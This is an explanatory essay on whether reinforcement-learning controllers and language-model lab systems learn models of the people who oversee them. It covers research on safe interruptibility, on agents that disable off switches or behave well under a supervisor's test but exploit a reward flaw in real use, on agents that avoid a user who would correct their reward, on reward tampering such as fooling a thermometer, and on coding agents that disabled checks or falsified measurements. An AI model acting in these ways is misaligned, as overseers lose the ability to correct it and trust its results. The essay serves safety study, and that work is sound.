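Most of these systems had considerable help in finding people. Blevins and Quigley supplied authors' names, and Beker and colleagues supplied chemists' choices as the correct answers. An agent rewarded only for a higher yield or a lower electricity bill has no such help. It would develop a model of people only if doing so improved its score, and a good load meter or a short planning horizon can remove most of that benefit.

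*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) provides more direct evidence about what agents learn. Wichers trained reinforcement-learning agents in environments that contained simulated humans, then tried to predict from the agents' neural networks how well the current situation suited those humans. These predictions were better than predictions from the raw state of the environment, which had an AUROC of 0.8. The agents had apparently put information about the humans' preferences into a more usable form. Wichers also reports evidence that agents do not learn human preferences in environments without real or simulated humans.

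The simulated humans were much simpler than real operators, and information can be extracted from a network even if the agent doesn't use it. Even so, the result gives some support to Kumar and Garrabrant's guess that an AI trained in an automatically generated world would be less likely to develop human models. Real plants fall between Wichers's two kinds of environment, because people are seldom in view but sometimes intervene. A controller could probably learn more from those interventions than from the pipes and old records people left behind, because interventions show how people respond to its actions.

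## What does an agent learn from operators who can overrule it?

Suppose an agent that controls a cooling plant can choose a bold setting, which saves 10 units of energy per step, or a cautious one, which saves 7. An operator dislikes the bold setting and replaces it 40 per cent of the time with one that saves 2. Choosing the bold setting then saves an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 units. If training credits each result to the setting the agent chose, the agent will value the bold setting at 6.8 and learn to choose the cautious one. If training credits the setting the plant actually used, the agent will keep the values 10 and 7 and go on choosing the bold setting, however often the operator steps in.

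The values of the agent that turned cautious now reflect how often the operator steps in. The agent would have stayed bold if the operator had stepped in less than 37.5 per cent of the time, since (10 − 7) / (10 − 2) = 0.375. But it stores just the number 6.8, which a valve that stuck 40 per cent of the time could also have produced, so this is still only a trace of the operator. An agent that kept separate values for each shift and room temperature would learn when the operator tends to step in, which is much closer to a behavioural model.

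The agent that stays bold learns nothing about the operator, so it loses 0.2 units per step. Some safety researchers think such losses are worth accepting, because an agent that learns how much it loses when overruled may also learn to prevent overrides.

### Learning as though nobody will interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These shutdowns make outdoor work less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, though nobody meant to change its task.

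Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy. A rule I(s) determines whether to interrupt the agent in state s, and a substitute policy sets what it does instead. The agent follows the substitute policy with probability θ · I(s), where θ is the chance that an interruption takes effect, and otherwise follows its own. The agent is safely interruptible if, as it learns and θ rises to 1, its own policy approaches the best policy for the task without interruptions. Such an agent doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

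Orseau and Armstrong tested this definition on two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, both move the value of the action just carried out towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action carried out next

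Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. In the opening example, both algorithms would keep the values 10 and 7, because both update the value of the action carried out. For the next step, Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in s′, even if an operator is about to prevent it, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually follows, even if an operator imposes it.

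In a small example, an agent can stay in one state for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a second state for a reward of 1. The second state also offers a reward of 1, but an interruption there forces the agent to take an action that earns nothing. With γ at 0.5, staying forever is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still values moving at 2.

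Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also repair Sarsa by computing its update target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An operator who always stopped it at the same point would prevent this, so interruptions must sometimes fail. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the probability θ that an interruption works is 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state. An interruption would then fail one time in ten after 100 visits, and one time in a hundred after 10,000. No one running a chemical plant would accept a stop button that sometimes fails, but the agent could do this part of its learning in a simulator.

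The proof also assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment. Suppose that the bold setting saves 12 units in ordinary conditions but only 7 when a pump is failing, which happens 40 per cent of the time. Its average is still 10. The operator can hear the pump and steps in exactly when it is failing, but the agent has no sensor for it. The records then show the bold setting only in ordinary conditions, so Q-learning values it at 12. The operator's interventions have therefore influenced what the agent learns, by making it overestimate the bold setting. Deleting the interrupted steps from the data would produce the same error, and Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that such deletions are likely to introduce a bias.

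### Ignoring, avoiding and outwitting a supervisor

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied a broader range of interventions. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the environment receives the action the policy selects. They added a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent has policy π. This function can describe an operator's override, a worn motor, or a supervisor who tests the whole policy before letting the agent act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew this setting to make clear that the agent observes the state, but not the modification, before it decides.

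In their main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10 per cent of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. In either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent loses 3.

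Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on this problem 100 times each. "Empirical Sarsa" is the ordinary version, and "Virtual Sarsa" works like Orseau and Armstrong's repaired one. The evolution strategy tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that earn more. Each algorithm reached the same policy in every run, and the last column gives the average reward that this policy implies, without discounting:

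| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

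An agent that did the task as intended in both places would average 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do much worse because they ignore the supervisor, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they are probably the best agents to have because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. Empirical Sarsa avoids the place where the supervisor would intervene. The evolution strategy behaves well in testing but exploits the flaw in real use.

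The policy behind this last result consists of only three choices, too few to include a representation of the supervisor. Trial and error found a combination that passed the test, and the result looks like deception. Keeping models of minds out of the agent would therefore not have prevented it. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly over policies could easily be made safely interruptible. This method evidently needs some change before it is.

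Langlois and Everitt also used simplified versions of two tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless it first steps on a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can collect a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not disable the off switch, but they collected the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

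An algorithm that ignores every change to its actions cannot distinguish an operator's override from damage to its own equipment. In a plant, it might tolerate operators but never learn to allow for a faulty valve. Designers can sometimes make an agent treat the two differently by choosing which action to record in the training data. If they record the command the agent sent to a faulty valve, the agent learns to allow for the fault. If they record an operator's setting in place of the agent's, a Q-learning agent ignores the override. This works only when the change depends on what the agent does in the current state, and not on a test of its whole policy.

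Some roboticists want the agent to learn from interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, which treats the start of each human takeover as a negative reward. If that were the only reward, the cooling agent would become cautious no matter how much energy the bold setting saved. But takeovers are an imperfect guide to good behaviour. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 52 to 70 per cent of cases. A robot trained to avoid takeovers would learn partly about the task and partly about how long people wait before stepping in.

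### When staff decide whether to follow advice

An advisory system, like Google's before it took direct control, gives staff many more chances to refuse. Suppose a bold setting saves 10 units and a cautious one saves 7, while rejecting a recommendation saves nothing. If staff accept half of the bold recommendations and nine in ten of the cautious ones, bold advice saves 5 units on average and cautious advice saves 6.3. An agent that learns from the results of its advice will become cautious, although the bold setting would save more if staff used it.

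Whether this is a fault depends on why the staff refuse. If they know about a weak pump that the agent cannot observe, the agent is right to take account of their refusals. If they merely dislike unfamiliar settings, the agent has learned to work around a prejudice. The acceptance rates are the same in both cases, so the agent would need a model of the staff's minds, or at least more data, to tell them apart.

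An agent that learns only from the settings staff carry out can again keep the values 10 and 7. It will continue to give bold advice, half of which staff will ignore. This seems safer, but it could be a nuisance in a control room. It would also give engineers a reason to add staff acceptance to the agent's goals, which would reward it directly for predicting people.

The incentive grows if the agent can influence how staff receive its advice. Suppose it can attach one of three stock explanations to each recommendation, and one of them raises the acceptance of bold advice from 50 to 80 per cent. Bold advice with that explanation saves 8 units, so an agent that learns from results will use the explanation whether or not it is true. The agent needs only a record of which explanation works, and such a record is the most basic kind of behavioural model.

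### Incentives to change one's own inputs

An agent that ignores individual overrides might still gain by changing how people behave later. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and revealed if training would lead a capable enough learner to adopt that behaviour. An incentive to keep operators content for the sake of next month's savings may be present in many plants, but training that rewards a controller only for the next five minutes should not reveal it.

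Krueger and colleagues studied when such incentives stay hidden by building a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a unit and raises the next one by a whole unit. In a plant, the equivalent might be a mild setting that wastes some energy this hour but leads the operator to relax a limit in the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. But the researchers trained the agents to count only the current reward, so the agents should always defect.

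With a basic learning algorithm, the agents rarely learned to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and a program regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, many agents learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacements. An agent that has been cooperating already benefits from its earlier cooperation when the program compares scores, so the program is more likely to copy it.

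Q-learning sometimes failed without any such program. In three of five runs, the agent settled into cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It did not observe its own previous action, but it tended to repeat it. Most acts of cooperation therefore followed another and earned 0, while most defections followed another defection and earned −0.5. As a result, the agent's estimate of the value of cooperating included some of the effect of its previous action. Orseau and Armstrong's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the agent observes the full state. A plant controller that cannot observe its operators' mood is in a similar position.

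Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected which users stayed and what they liked. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also caused larger shifts in the users' interests and the mix of users. The experiment shows that changing the training method can make a learner exploit these effects more, even if its stated goal stays the same. It doesn't show how strong the effects are in reality, because the researchers built them into the simulation.

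Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its actions. This nearly eliminated the problem in the cooperation game, although agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time in small populations with very frequent replacements. It did not work for the news recommender. A company with several similar plants could rotate controllers between them, but the method assumes that the copies do not affect one another, and operators at different sites may well talk to each other.

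People can also do the job of the program that replaces weak learners. If a company tries four controllers for three months each and keeps the one that saved the most energy, it may favour a controller that operators rarely override, even if that controller was trained to look only five minutes ahead. But selection among only four candidates is probably weak.

### Would these effects appear in a real plant?

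To learn from overrides, an agent would need them to be frequent or to cause very large losses. In the opening example, an agent would have to choose boldly about 1,500 times to estimate the value of boldness to within 0.1 units (one standard error), half of the gap between 6.8 and 7. With one choice every five minutes, that would take about five days. But if operators stepped in once a month, the agent would have only a dozen examples a year, each in different weather. Larger losses can make up for some of this rarity. If each override shut down the plant and lost 100 units, caution would be the better choice once operators replaced more than 2.7 per cent of bold choices, and a few examples might be enough to show it.

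The agent must also keep learning after deployment, or at least train on records made while people could overrule it. Robots increasingly do this. The system in *AutoIntervene* (2026) hands control to an operator when a robot's planned actions look unreliable, uses the operator's corrections to update the policy, and redeploys it. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) tracks the share of steps under human control during training. By contrast, the plasma controllers that Degrave and colleagues trained in a simulator did not learn during experiments, and nobody took over from the ENEOS controller during its 35-day trial.

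Finally, the operators' actions have to affect the data the agent learns from. The cooling controller tested by Luo and colleagues is the most informative case, because it retrained every day and people could switch it off. The building-management system could change the controller's settings before passing them to the equipment, and Luo and colleagues describe that system as part of the environment. This suggests that training credited results to the settings the controller chose. If so, the controller could have learned to allow for the changes.

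There is some indirect evidence that a controller could learn to cancel an operator's changes. The controller corrected for a sensor that read 2 °F too high by requesting 47 °F from a chiller to get water at 45 °F. If the building-management system or an operator had routinely lowered its set points by 2 °F, the same kind of learning would probably have led it to request 2 °F more, cancelling the change without representing who made it or why.

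When the controller was switched off, the old rules ran the plant, and the engineers eventually trained the controller only on data from periods when it was in control. Its reward included no penalty for losing control, and it looked only 15 minutes ahead, so staying switched on could earn it almost no extra reward. The engineers decided whether to deploy a new version mainly by testing whether the model reproduced known physical relationships, which gave them less opportunity to favour versions that happened to please the operators.

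The engineers did learn from these interruptions. When the controller lost control, they sometimes traced the cause to faulty sensor data and corrected it. But Luo and colleagues do not report how often anyone switched the controller off or whether it learned to anticipate being switched off. No published field report from a cooling plant, chemical plant or tokamak seems to show a controller learning to predict or avoid its operators' overrides. This absence is weak evidence that controllers don't learn to do so, because the reports give measurements of energy, temperature and stability, and none describes a test for such learning.

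## Do goals written by people make the agent model people?

A controller that no operator touches still gets its goal from people. Somebody decided that the cooling agent should save electricity and that a room above 27 °C is too warm. *Thoughts on Human Models* warns that even tasks that look independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". The mass transit system is an obvious case, because it is hard to specify a good one without describing the people it moves. Kumar and Garrabrant think that abstract puzzles leak more of this information if the setter built them from practical human problems.

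A reward can reflect what people want without containing enough information for an agent to work out what they want. Even an agent that could work it out may have nothing to gain by doing so.

### What a fixed formula reveals

Suppose the weight λ in the cooling reward is 40 kWh per degree. Anyone who reads the formula can infer that whoever wrote it would use up to 40 kWh to avoid one degree of overheating for five minutes. The round number also suggests that somebody chose it by judgement. But the formula doesn't show whether that person was worried about staff, computers or the terms of a lease.

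An agent might gain a little from guessing the engineer's habits while it is still learning. If it doesn't yet know whether the limit is 26 or 27 °C, a model of engineers could suggest which is more likely. But a single reward received at 26.5 °C shows which is right, because a penalty appears only if the limit is 26. After that, the best policy depends on the formula and on how the plant behaves. The engineer's wishes affect the agent's reward only through the formula, so an agent that knows the formula gains nothing from knowing them.

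The formula may also differ from what its author wanted. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to stack blocks but learns to flip them over, because its reward depends on the height of a block's bottom face. Even a perfect understanding of what the engineers wanted would have earned the agent no extra reward.

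The same reasoning applies to most of the physical settings. Engineers' choices shaped the plasma and chip-layout rewards, but a program computes the score the same way no matter who made those choices. Likewise, the measured yield that a laboratory optimiser receives doesn't depend on who chose yield as the goal. As long as the score is fixed and computed, none of these systems can score higher by learning about the people who defined it.

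### Scoring results and scoring methods

In their 2021 debate, Rohin Shah and Garrabrant drew a distinction that helps explain why an AI can learn so little about people from such rewards. When people score only an AI's results, the scores can be nearly independent of the people who give them. The scores contain much more information about those people if they also judge how the AI reached its results, because nobody seems to have a standard of good reasoning that doesn't rest on human judgement. Shah admitted that he hadn't appreciated this at the start of the debate.

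The difference could be large. A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A reward formula with three settings, each chosen to three digits, contains about 30 bits, not counting the formula's form. Ten thousand yes-or-no verdicts from a judge contain up to 10,000 bits. Much of that information would be about the designs, but the rest would be about the judge's preferences.

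Engineers can sometimes score an agent's method without judging it case by case. The plasma team, for example, added a reward term to stop its controller from straining the machine. The engineers at ENEOS came closer to judging the agent themselves, because they sent the distillation agent back for training when they found its behaviour hard to explain.

Shah thinks the task matters more than the source of the feedback. An AI that works on physics need not learn much about people even if people supply its feedback, whereas one that sells things has to model customers however its developers score it. He guessed, using a number he said he had made up, that scoring the method might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only about 1 per cent to a marketing system.

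Garrabrant doubts that choosing a physical task is enough. Overseeing an AI draws on much of what makes the overseers human, so oversight can bring in information about people that the task left out. He also suspects that even a little of this information could bring a system closer to manipulating people. The wider disagreement about whether to avoid human models has little bearing on a cooling agent with a computed reward, because its task and feedback are mostly about machines, but it begins to matter when engineers judge how the agent works.

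### When it would pay to know the engineer

An agent gains from knowing its engineer's preferences if the target is ambiguous. Suppose its reward is a monthly grade from an engineer who has never written down a temperature limit. Running the rooms warm earns 10 points from a tolerant engineer and loses 20 with a strict one, while running them cool earns nothing with either. If the two kinds of engineer are equally common, an agent that can't tell them apart expects to lose 5 points by running warm, so it runs cool. An agent that can tell them apart runs warm only for the tolerant ones and earns 5 points on average. The engineer could remove this advantage by writing down a limit and having a program apply it.

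A clear target can have the same effect if a person decides whether the agent has met it. In a small study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched videos of simulated robots and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected, which the paper calls naturalness. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Two raters from the same team are very weak evidence, but the finding fits the distinction between results and methods. An agent rewarded for natural movement would have more to gain from learning its particular judge's tastes than one rewarded for completing the task.

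The raters did agree about the humanoid robots. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's computed reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some robots flailed. A high computed score therefore did not show that a policy had learned how people expect a body to move.

The raters were less reliable when success depended on something a camera barely shows, such as how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm. Their completion ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the benchmark scores on a set of assistive tasks, compared with 0.78 on simpler tasks such as pressing a button. An agent rewarded by such ratings would gain from learning what its raters can't see. The same could happen in a laboratory if a chemist used a graph to judge whether each sample was a success.

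### Reward tampering

An agent can sometimes raise its score by interfering with the scoring. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of doing this. The agent can change the program that computes its reward or corrupt the information that the program receives. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to be at its destination and stops driving.

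A cooling agent might find something similar. Suppose a room is at 29 °C and λ is 40. Leaving the room alone gives a reward of −80, and cooling it to 27 °C uses 60 kWh, for a reward of −60. But aiming a jet of cold air at the thermometer uses only 15 kWh and lowers the reading to 26 °C, for a reward of −15, although the room is still hot. The agent could find this trick by trial and error, without any information about people.

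Flipping the block is a different kind of failure, because the sensor measured exactly what the engineers had asked for, but they had asked for the wrong thing. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction and argues that the two kinds of failure need different remedies. Engineers can fix the block problem with a better reward, but to fix the thermometer problem they have to keep the measurement out of the agent's control.

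Opryshko and colleagues tested what ordinary learning algorithms do when sensors fail. In one simulation, an optical sensor malfunctioned whenever a running robot moved fast with its front end low, and the robot then received a false bonus. The ordinary algorithms learned to collect such bonuses at the expense of the real task, although the simulations contained no people to model.

A shortcut can also disrupt learning. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), small simulated agents solved their task in all 20 training runs, but in only 4 of 20 when they had an extra action that tampered with their own reward signal. They used this action more often than chance early in training and less often than chance near the end, so the main problem may have been disrupted learning rather than a lasting habit of tampering.

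Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that reinforcement-learning agents were mostly incapable of serious tampering. That is no longer true of agents that write and run code. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites cases in which they disabled checks, leaked the correct answers or falsified measurements. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested could choose only 12 plant settings, so it presumably couldn't edit its reward program. That wouldn't rule out a trick like the one with the thermometer.

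A model of people becomes useful for tampering when people can change the reward. In a simple grid world described by Everitt and colleagues, an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward mistakenly favours rocks until it visits the user, who corrects the error. An agent that judges its plans by its present reward, and foresees that the correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The only model of the user it needs is that a visit leads to a correction. An agent that plans as though its present reward will never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it ends up collecting diamonds. In a plant, the user's counterpart would be an engineer who occasionally revises λ.

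Some remedies for tampering would deliberately give an agent a model of minds. In one that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent treats its users' feedback as evidence of what they really want, and pursues that instead of a computed reward. Under certain assumptions, the agent would then influence the feedback only to learn more from it. This could still go badly, and they give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

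Other remedies don't require a model of people. A designer could base the reward on the agent's best estimate of the room's temperature instead of the thermometer's reading. An agent that knew what the cold jet was doing would still estimate 29 °C, so it would gain nothing from the jet. This works only if the reward program can correctly interpret the agent's estimate.

Opryshko and colleagues had the agent check some experiences before learning from them. When a reward differs enough from the agent's prediction, the agent forecasts how its policy would develop with and without that experience. It then scores both policies by its current estimate of their value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Across seven simulated tasks, this method did about as well as training on the true reward. But it requires initial data free of tampering, and it made training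 on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

### Selection through repeated redesign

Even if an agent gains nothing from learning about its engineers, their judgement can gradually shape it as they redesign it. "A Bird's-Eye View" describes the usual routine as a loop in which engineers propose a reward, train a policy, look at what it does and revise the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed rewards for self-driving cars. Researchers behind eight publications answered, and all had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with the policy.

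Even experts can get this process wrong. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards and found signs of overfitting, meaning that a reward suits the trials used to tune it but not others. The experts also tended to judge each action separately, whereas the algorithms maximise the total reward. For example, a robot might receive 1 point for every step it spends beside a valve and 10 points for closing it, which ends the task. Each reward seems sensible on its own, but a robot that stands beside the valve for 50 steps earns 50 points without closing it, which is more than it would get for closing it straight away.

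Repeated redesign also selects for whatever gets past review, as Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out. The strength of this selection depends on how the engineers respond to a rejection. In the earlier example, reviewers approved 36 good designs and 6 bad ones out of 100, so an approved design had an 86 per cent chance of being good. If the engineers discard every rejected design and train a new one in the same way, that chance stays at 86 per cent however many attempts it takes, because each attempt has the same odds.

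If they repair the rejected designs, the chance that an approved design is good can fall. Suppose they revise the 54 bad designs that looked bad. A third become good, a third keep their fault but no longer show it, and a third still look bad. The revisions add 18 good designs, but the reviewers have now approved 54 good designs and 24 bad ones, so the chance is 69 per cent. In the same example, a system with its own model of approval reduced the chance to 43 per cent.

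These numbers are invented, but there is good reason to expect redesign to have the weaker effect. Twenty yes-or-no reviews supply at most 20 bits of selection. A chip-layout agent rewarded by a model of its reviewers' approval would receive a verdict on each of hundreds of thousands of attempts. Engineers who rewrite the reward after a review pass on more than one bit per review, but probably still far less information than those verdicts would.

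A faulty policy can survive this selection without representing the reviewers at all, if its fault is one they can't see. Selection could become stronger as developers automate the loop. In many methods that "A Bird's-Eye View" compares, a language model writes and revises the rewards, and one search can train 40 policies. If a person or program picks the winners from videos, each round favours whatever looks right on video.

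Engineers can guard against this by holding back one measurement until the design is finished. One simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A force reading would reveal this even if a video did not. The reading stops being an independent check once the engineers start revising the design to improve that reading.

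## What changes when a language model runs the laboratory or the plant?

Most of the agents described so far begin with no knowledge of people and acquire some only if it raises their score. A language model begins with a great deal, because its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pre-training. People wrote most of that text, and much of it is about what they did, wanted and believed. The next line of an annoyed engineer's email, for example, is easier to predict if the model represents what is annoying the engineer. A language model put in charge of an empty cooling plant therefore already has at least a detailed behavioural model of people, and probably something that works like a model of minds.

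A controller with a good load meter or a five-minute planning horizon may have no reason to learn about its operators, but it keeps what it already knows about them. Using that knowledge is also much easier than acquiring it. The agent in the earlier override example needed about five days of trial and error to learn that acting boldly didn't improve its results. A language model that reads "please leave this set point alone until Monday" in the shift log can predict an override before trying anything.

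The same knowledge can make a language model a better controller. When the company in the earlier example announces that it will charge departments for electricity, the model can read the announcement and predict that departments will move heavy computing to cheaper hours.

### Coscientist

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an early system that connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. A user typed a request in ordinary English. GPT-4 then chose among four commands, which let it search the web, read equipment manuals, run calculations and carry out experiments.

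In the main test, Coscientist received a plate of ingredients and instructions to perform two palladium reactions, including the Suzuki coupling that Beker and colleagues studied. It looked up the reactions, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a robot that dispenses liquids. The program used the wrong name for a heater command, so Coscientist consulted the manual and corrected it. Staff moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. Measurements showed that both products had formed, though the test did not compare Coscientist with a chemist. About half of its web searches led to Wikipedia, so human writing influenced the experiment during the test as well as through pre-training.

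Boiko and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could improve a reaction by learning from results. This part involved no laboratory. They used two published datasets that listed the yield for every combination of conditions, and GPT-4 had 20 attempts to find a good one, enough to try between 5 and 7 per cent of the combinations. The score after each attempt was

(best yield so far − average yield) / (highest yield − average yield)

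If the average yield is 40 per cent and the highest is 90, a combination that yields 80 scores 0.8. On the Suzuki dataset, GPT-4 scored higher than a standard Bayesian optimiser, which starts with no knowledge of palladium chemistry.

Pre-training is the obvious explanation for this, but the evidence is mixed. Some of GPT-4's first guesses were poor unless Boiko and colleagues gave it ten example yields. They could not tell whether the datasets had been in its training data. They thought its first guesses would have been better if it had seen the datasets, which is reasonable, but it could still have remembered them partially.

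### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The most thoroughly documented recent case comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how GPT-5 designed experiments in cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The mixture contains cell extract, DNA that encodes the protein, and many cheaper chemicals called reagents.

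GPT-5 set the amount of each reagent in each mixture to minimize the cost per gram of a fluorescent protein. A program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out. Robots then mixed the ingredients, incubated them and measured how much protein had formed. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures. GPT-5 designed the first round with no examples or earlier results, so it relied entirely on its training.

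Staff wrote the robots' protocols and prepared and loaded the ingredients. GPT-5 wrote notes criticising the large differences between copies of the same mixture, and staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. After the third round, staff introduced a new DNA design and a better way of making the extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and a 2025 paper by Olsen and colleagues that described the cheapest mixture then known.

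The best new mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the $698 that Olsen and colleagues had reported. It also produced 27 per cent more protein per litre (3.04 grams against 2.39). Smith and colleagues took the older figures from the published paper and did not run the two mixtures side by side. Costs and yields improved sharply in the fourth round, after staff had changed the DNA, the extract, the data and GPT-5's tools together, so the results do not show how much each change contributed.

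GPT-5's choices seem to account for less of the saving than the headline figure implies. A litre of Olsen and colleagues' mixture cost $1,676, over 90 per cent of which was for extract and DNA. A litre of the new mixture cost about 422 × 3.04 = $1,283, or $393 less. The reagents, which GPT-5 chose, fell from roughly $143 to $79 a litre, a saving of only $64. The rest came from using less extract and DNA, in amounts that Ginkgo's standard protocol had fixed. GPT-5's reagents may also have lowered the cost per gram by raising the yield, but the staff's new DNA and extract probably did so too. Smith and colleagues report no comparison with a conventional optimiser working with the same robots, which would have been useful.

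GPT-5 also had more ways to use knowledge of people than a conventional optimiser would. It wrote notebook entries for staff, many of which recommended reagents that the laboratory did not stock. Staff asked GPT-5 to rank its suggestions and bought those that were commercially available. In a causal influence diagram, a path would run from GPT-5's notes through the staff's purchases to the cost of later mixtures. An optimiser that outputs only quantities has no such path. An agent that had one and planned several rounds ahead could gain from knowing which arguments persuade staff, though nothing suggests that GPT-5 wrote its notes with this in mind.

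The additional data also reflected people's activity. For example, GPT-5 received the actual incubation times, which could rise from 20 hours to as much as 30 when the laboratory was busy. A Bayesian optimiser would treat the 30 hours only as a number, while GPT-5 could use what it learned in training about busy laboratories to connect the delay with other people's work, if that were useful.

Human judgement also entered the choice of experiments. In the first three rounds, a second language model, told to act as a "principal investigator", graded GPT-5's designs to help decide which ones to run. The project's goal was a measured cost, but these grades imitated a senior scientist's approval. The grading may not have helped. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low grades, and costs kept falling over the next two rounds without any grading. In the last round, the grades depended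 on how well GPT-5's reasoning matched criteria written by human experts. Shah and Garrabrant's distinction between scoring results and scoring methods applies here, although the grades were used only to help select designs and, as far as the paper reports, not to train GPT-5.

### Google, Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences

Google DeepMind plans its own laboratory in Britain. According to EFE's *Google DeepMind abrirá en Reino Unido su primer laboratorio de IA*, Britain's deputy prime minister said in February 2026 that the laboratory would open that year. The article describes robotic arms performing chemical and physical experiments around the clock without human intervention. In its own announcement in December 2025, DeepMind said that researchers would oversee the work and that the laboratory would be closely integrated with its Gemini models. The laboratory does not seem to have published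 any measurements yet.

Google has reported results from a smaller project with the chemistry company Molecule.one. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which summarises a November 2026 TechCrunch report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's model Maria together took three days to propose a new reaction that would remove a nitrogen atom and join two common molecular fragments. Maria set the conditions for 384 experiments, chemists adjusted the plan, and robots carried it out.

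The intermediate products did not lose the nitrogen atom as planned. Chemists found that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the models had noticed beforehand. One experiment without the problem ingredient had worked. The chemists and the models then designed 96 new experiments, and 37 succeeded. Six of seven later attempts to run the whole process in one container also succeeded. These are good results for a month's work, but there was no comparison with chemists working without the models. The main difficulty was chemical, so knowledge of people would have helped little.

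Periodic Labs, a company launched in 2025, wants to use experimental results as the reward for training its models. Its first major goal is a high-temperature superconductor, as its founders explain in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. Its models are supposed to read scientific papers, run simulations and choose experiments, while robots mix and heat powders. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company promises records of failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. These records could correct some of the bias that Beker and colleagues found in published chemistry.

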